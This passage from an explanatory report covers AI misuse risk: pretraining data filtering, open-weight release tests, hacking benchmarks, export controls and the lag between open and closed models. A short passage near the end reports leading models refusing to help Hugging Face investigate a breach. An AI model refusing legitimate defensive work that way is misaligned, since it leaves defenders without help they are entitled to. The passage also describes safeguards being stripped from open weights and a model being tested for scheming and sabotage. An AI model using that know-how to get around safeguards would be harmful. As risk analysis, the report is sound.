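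Results for software are more encouraging. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it describes, combining models helped less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

#### Shared judgements about the future

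The scenario of banks acting in unison depends on models making similar forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes every cautious forecast wrong in the same direction.

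Spiro then checked whether people on the forecasting site Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, and found no detectable effect. But the study had only 179 suitable questions, which gave it about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and outperformed all three models. Less experienced people may be more inclined to copy a chatbot's estimate.

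In Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring, using a variety of models greatly reduced the share of applicants who got no interviews, even though the models were far from independent. Twenty employers fill the same kind of job, and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If they all use the same model, 75% of applicants get no interviews, since every employer picks the same people. If each employer uses a randomly chosen model, about 20% get none. If the employers ranked applicants at random, the figure would be 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20% may be unsuited to the job, so 0.3% isn't the ideal.

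How well variety protects users also depends on where a fault comes from. The April 2025 update affected OpenAI's users, and a company with a tested substitute from another developer could have switched that weekend. A substitute protects much less against a misconception that both models learned from the same websites, or a weakness that both inherited from the same base model.

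## Whether dangerous capabilities can be held back, and for how long

Repairs do not stop people who want a dangerous capability, and anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and share the altered version. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. A developer that wants to withhold a dangerous capability therefore has to keep it out of the weights or delay publishing them.

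### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Later, safety training teaches the model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, where further training can make it usable again. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the model never learns the subject, and an attacker has to teach it to the model.

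In 2025, O'Brien and co-authors filtered text about biological threats out of a model's pretraining data. Their multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. According to Casper and colleagues, such filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about dangerous biology, though O'Brien's version also removed many harmless documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), undoing the filter's effect took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining take orders of magnitude less computing power to undo.

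305 million tokens would fill more than 2,000 long books, which is a serious obstacle for an amateur. But that is only about 0.03% of a pretraining run of a trillion tokens, so a well-funded laboratory could train on that much if it could collect enough relevant text. Only one group has to do this, since it can then share the result.

The 2026 study tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because Casper and colleagues had not known whether larger models would need more extensive filtering. However, viral proteins are easier to pick out than a dangerous paragraph, which may be part of an ordinary microbiology paper.

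Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes filters hard to compare. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

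In the studies Casper and colleagues reviewed, filtering worked best when developers removed a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. It did not produce lasting safeguards when the target was a general tendency, such as toxicity, or a very narrow scientific topic. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

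### Tests and staged releases

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how dangerous experts could make gpt-oss. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it access to the web, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

The gap in capability between open-weight and closed models could be very small. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang also reports OpenAI's conclusion that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities. The lower score is limited reassurance, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and cut them off, which it can't do to people who run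 gpt-oss-120b on their own hardware.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes internal tests of the company's open-weight model Inkling, a worst-case fine-tuning study, and trials by four outside organisations. Among these, FAR.AI tested whether Inkling would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming and sabotage. The internal results were in line with those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

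That conclusion was easier to reach because Inkling was not among the most capable models. The company recognises that a stronger model would need more caution, and proposes to widen access in steps, for example by first offering a monitored API and then allowing fine-tuning on the company's own computers. It wants these steps to be quick, so that what defenders learn from one model is still relevant when the next arrives.

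In August 2026, Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.AI also offered to let maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for bugs.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for finding and exploiting software flaws. Both companies can keep requiring registration for as long as a model stays hosted, whereas Z.AI's restrictions only give defenders a head start.

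### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Before Moonshot published the weights, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack.

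UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 achieved it in none.

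The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

An attacker can try again, though. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Repeated failures would be riskier for the attacker against a real company than in the simulation, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

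The comparison also makes K3 look relatively safer than it is in one respect, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that Moonshot then published the weights.

#### What Moonshot's filter achieved

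In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more training. During this extra training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the ability to two sources. Some security material was mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and some security tasks were part of the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

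Moonshot removed the security data at both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

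| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered version for release | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version without the filter | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the extra training would otherwise have added to K3's score, or about a sixth. An attacker who wanted the best open model on this test could also choose DeepSeek's.

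Moonshot's test must be easier than ExploitBench, because K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks by running code on the target, which it never managed in the institutes' test. So K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's test doesn't mean that it has overtaken the American models that succeeded in about half of the ExploitBench tasks.

This experiment also differed from O'Brien's because the filtering came after the original pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained K3, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The result shows that filtering this late does little to limit a skill so close to ordinary programming. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed security material from the start, which might also make the model worse at writing secure software.

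Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company doesn't want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says that closed models that have been available for at least three months are still better. Under this standard, open-weight models can become more dangerous as fast as closed models improve.

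TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights came out in early November. Outsiders can now test how cheaply fine-tuning restores the lost ability, but none appeared to have published such a test by early December. A well-resourced group might not need the filtered model, because it could add its own training to K3, whose weights are also public.

### What governments and hosting companies can still do

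On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same order to the developer of an open-weight model could stop official downloads, but not the use of existing copies.

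Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right points. Advanced chips are an obvious place to apply them, but even chip controls are difficult to enforce. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin.

China may also restrict exports. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a general programming model that can also do both. To cover open weights, it would have to take effect before they were published.

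Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such a request could end the model's official supply in Europe and persuade law-abiding companies to remove it from their products.

Hosting companies have more influence over very large models. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Running it requires far more computing power than most people own, so many users have to rent access from a company that can refuse them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, but those groups are also the most likely to have their own machines.

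#### Theft

A thief can spread a model that its developer never meant to publish. Moonshot's filter would make no difference to someone who stole the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. Attackers who stole a leading American model could have its abilities immediately, while open developers need months to catch up. The lack of confirmed public cases up to December 2025 is weak reassurance, because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet. A developer that keeps its weights private for safety reasons also has to protect them from intruders and its own staff.

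### How long defenders have

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Its score matches those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Barry's newer estimate doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

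An average also may not show how soon an open model first completes a task. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. K3, an open model, completed it about three months later, in July, in one of ten attempts. Open models will take longer to complete it reliably.

The closed models have since improved. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route for an attacker to find.

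GPT-6 Astra was already available by 23 October, when Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with it. If open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, an open model could match Astra by late April or May 2027 at the latest. With AISI's lower estimate of four months, that could happen by late February, less than three months after the results came out. These dates are rough, because AISI warned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps that closed models had made that spring.

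Finding flaws is now quick, but repairing them everywhere is slow. If organisations repaired 20% of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, the same invented rate as for replacing flawed models, 41% would still be vulnerable after four months and 21% after seven. Even at a much faster rate, many computers would still be vulnerable when an open model caught up.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which people called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency cybersecurity teams were under strain. Lambert saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to patch the internet, but expected the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

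Defenders also need access to the best models while the lead lasts, and safeguards can block their work. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios. Registering trusted defenders in advance could avoid this problem if small hospitals and volunteer programmers can register as easily as large companies.

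AISI's estimates cover only hacking. The lead may already be shorter on some biology tasks, as the narrow gap between gpt-oss and o3 suggests, and defences in biology take far longer to prepare.
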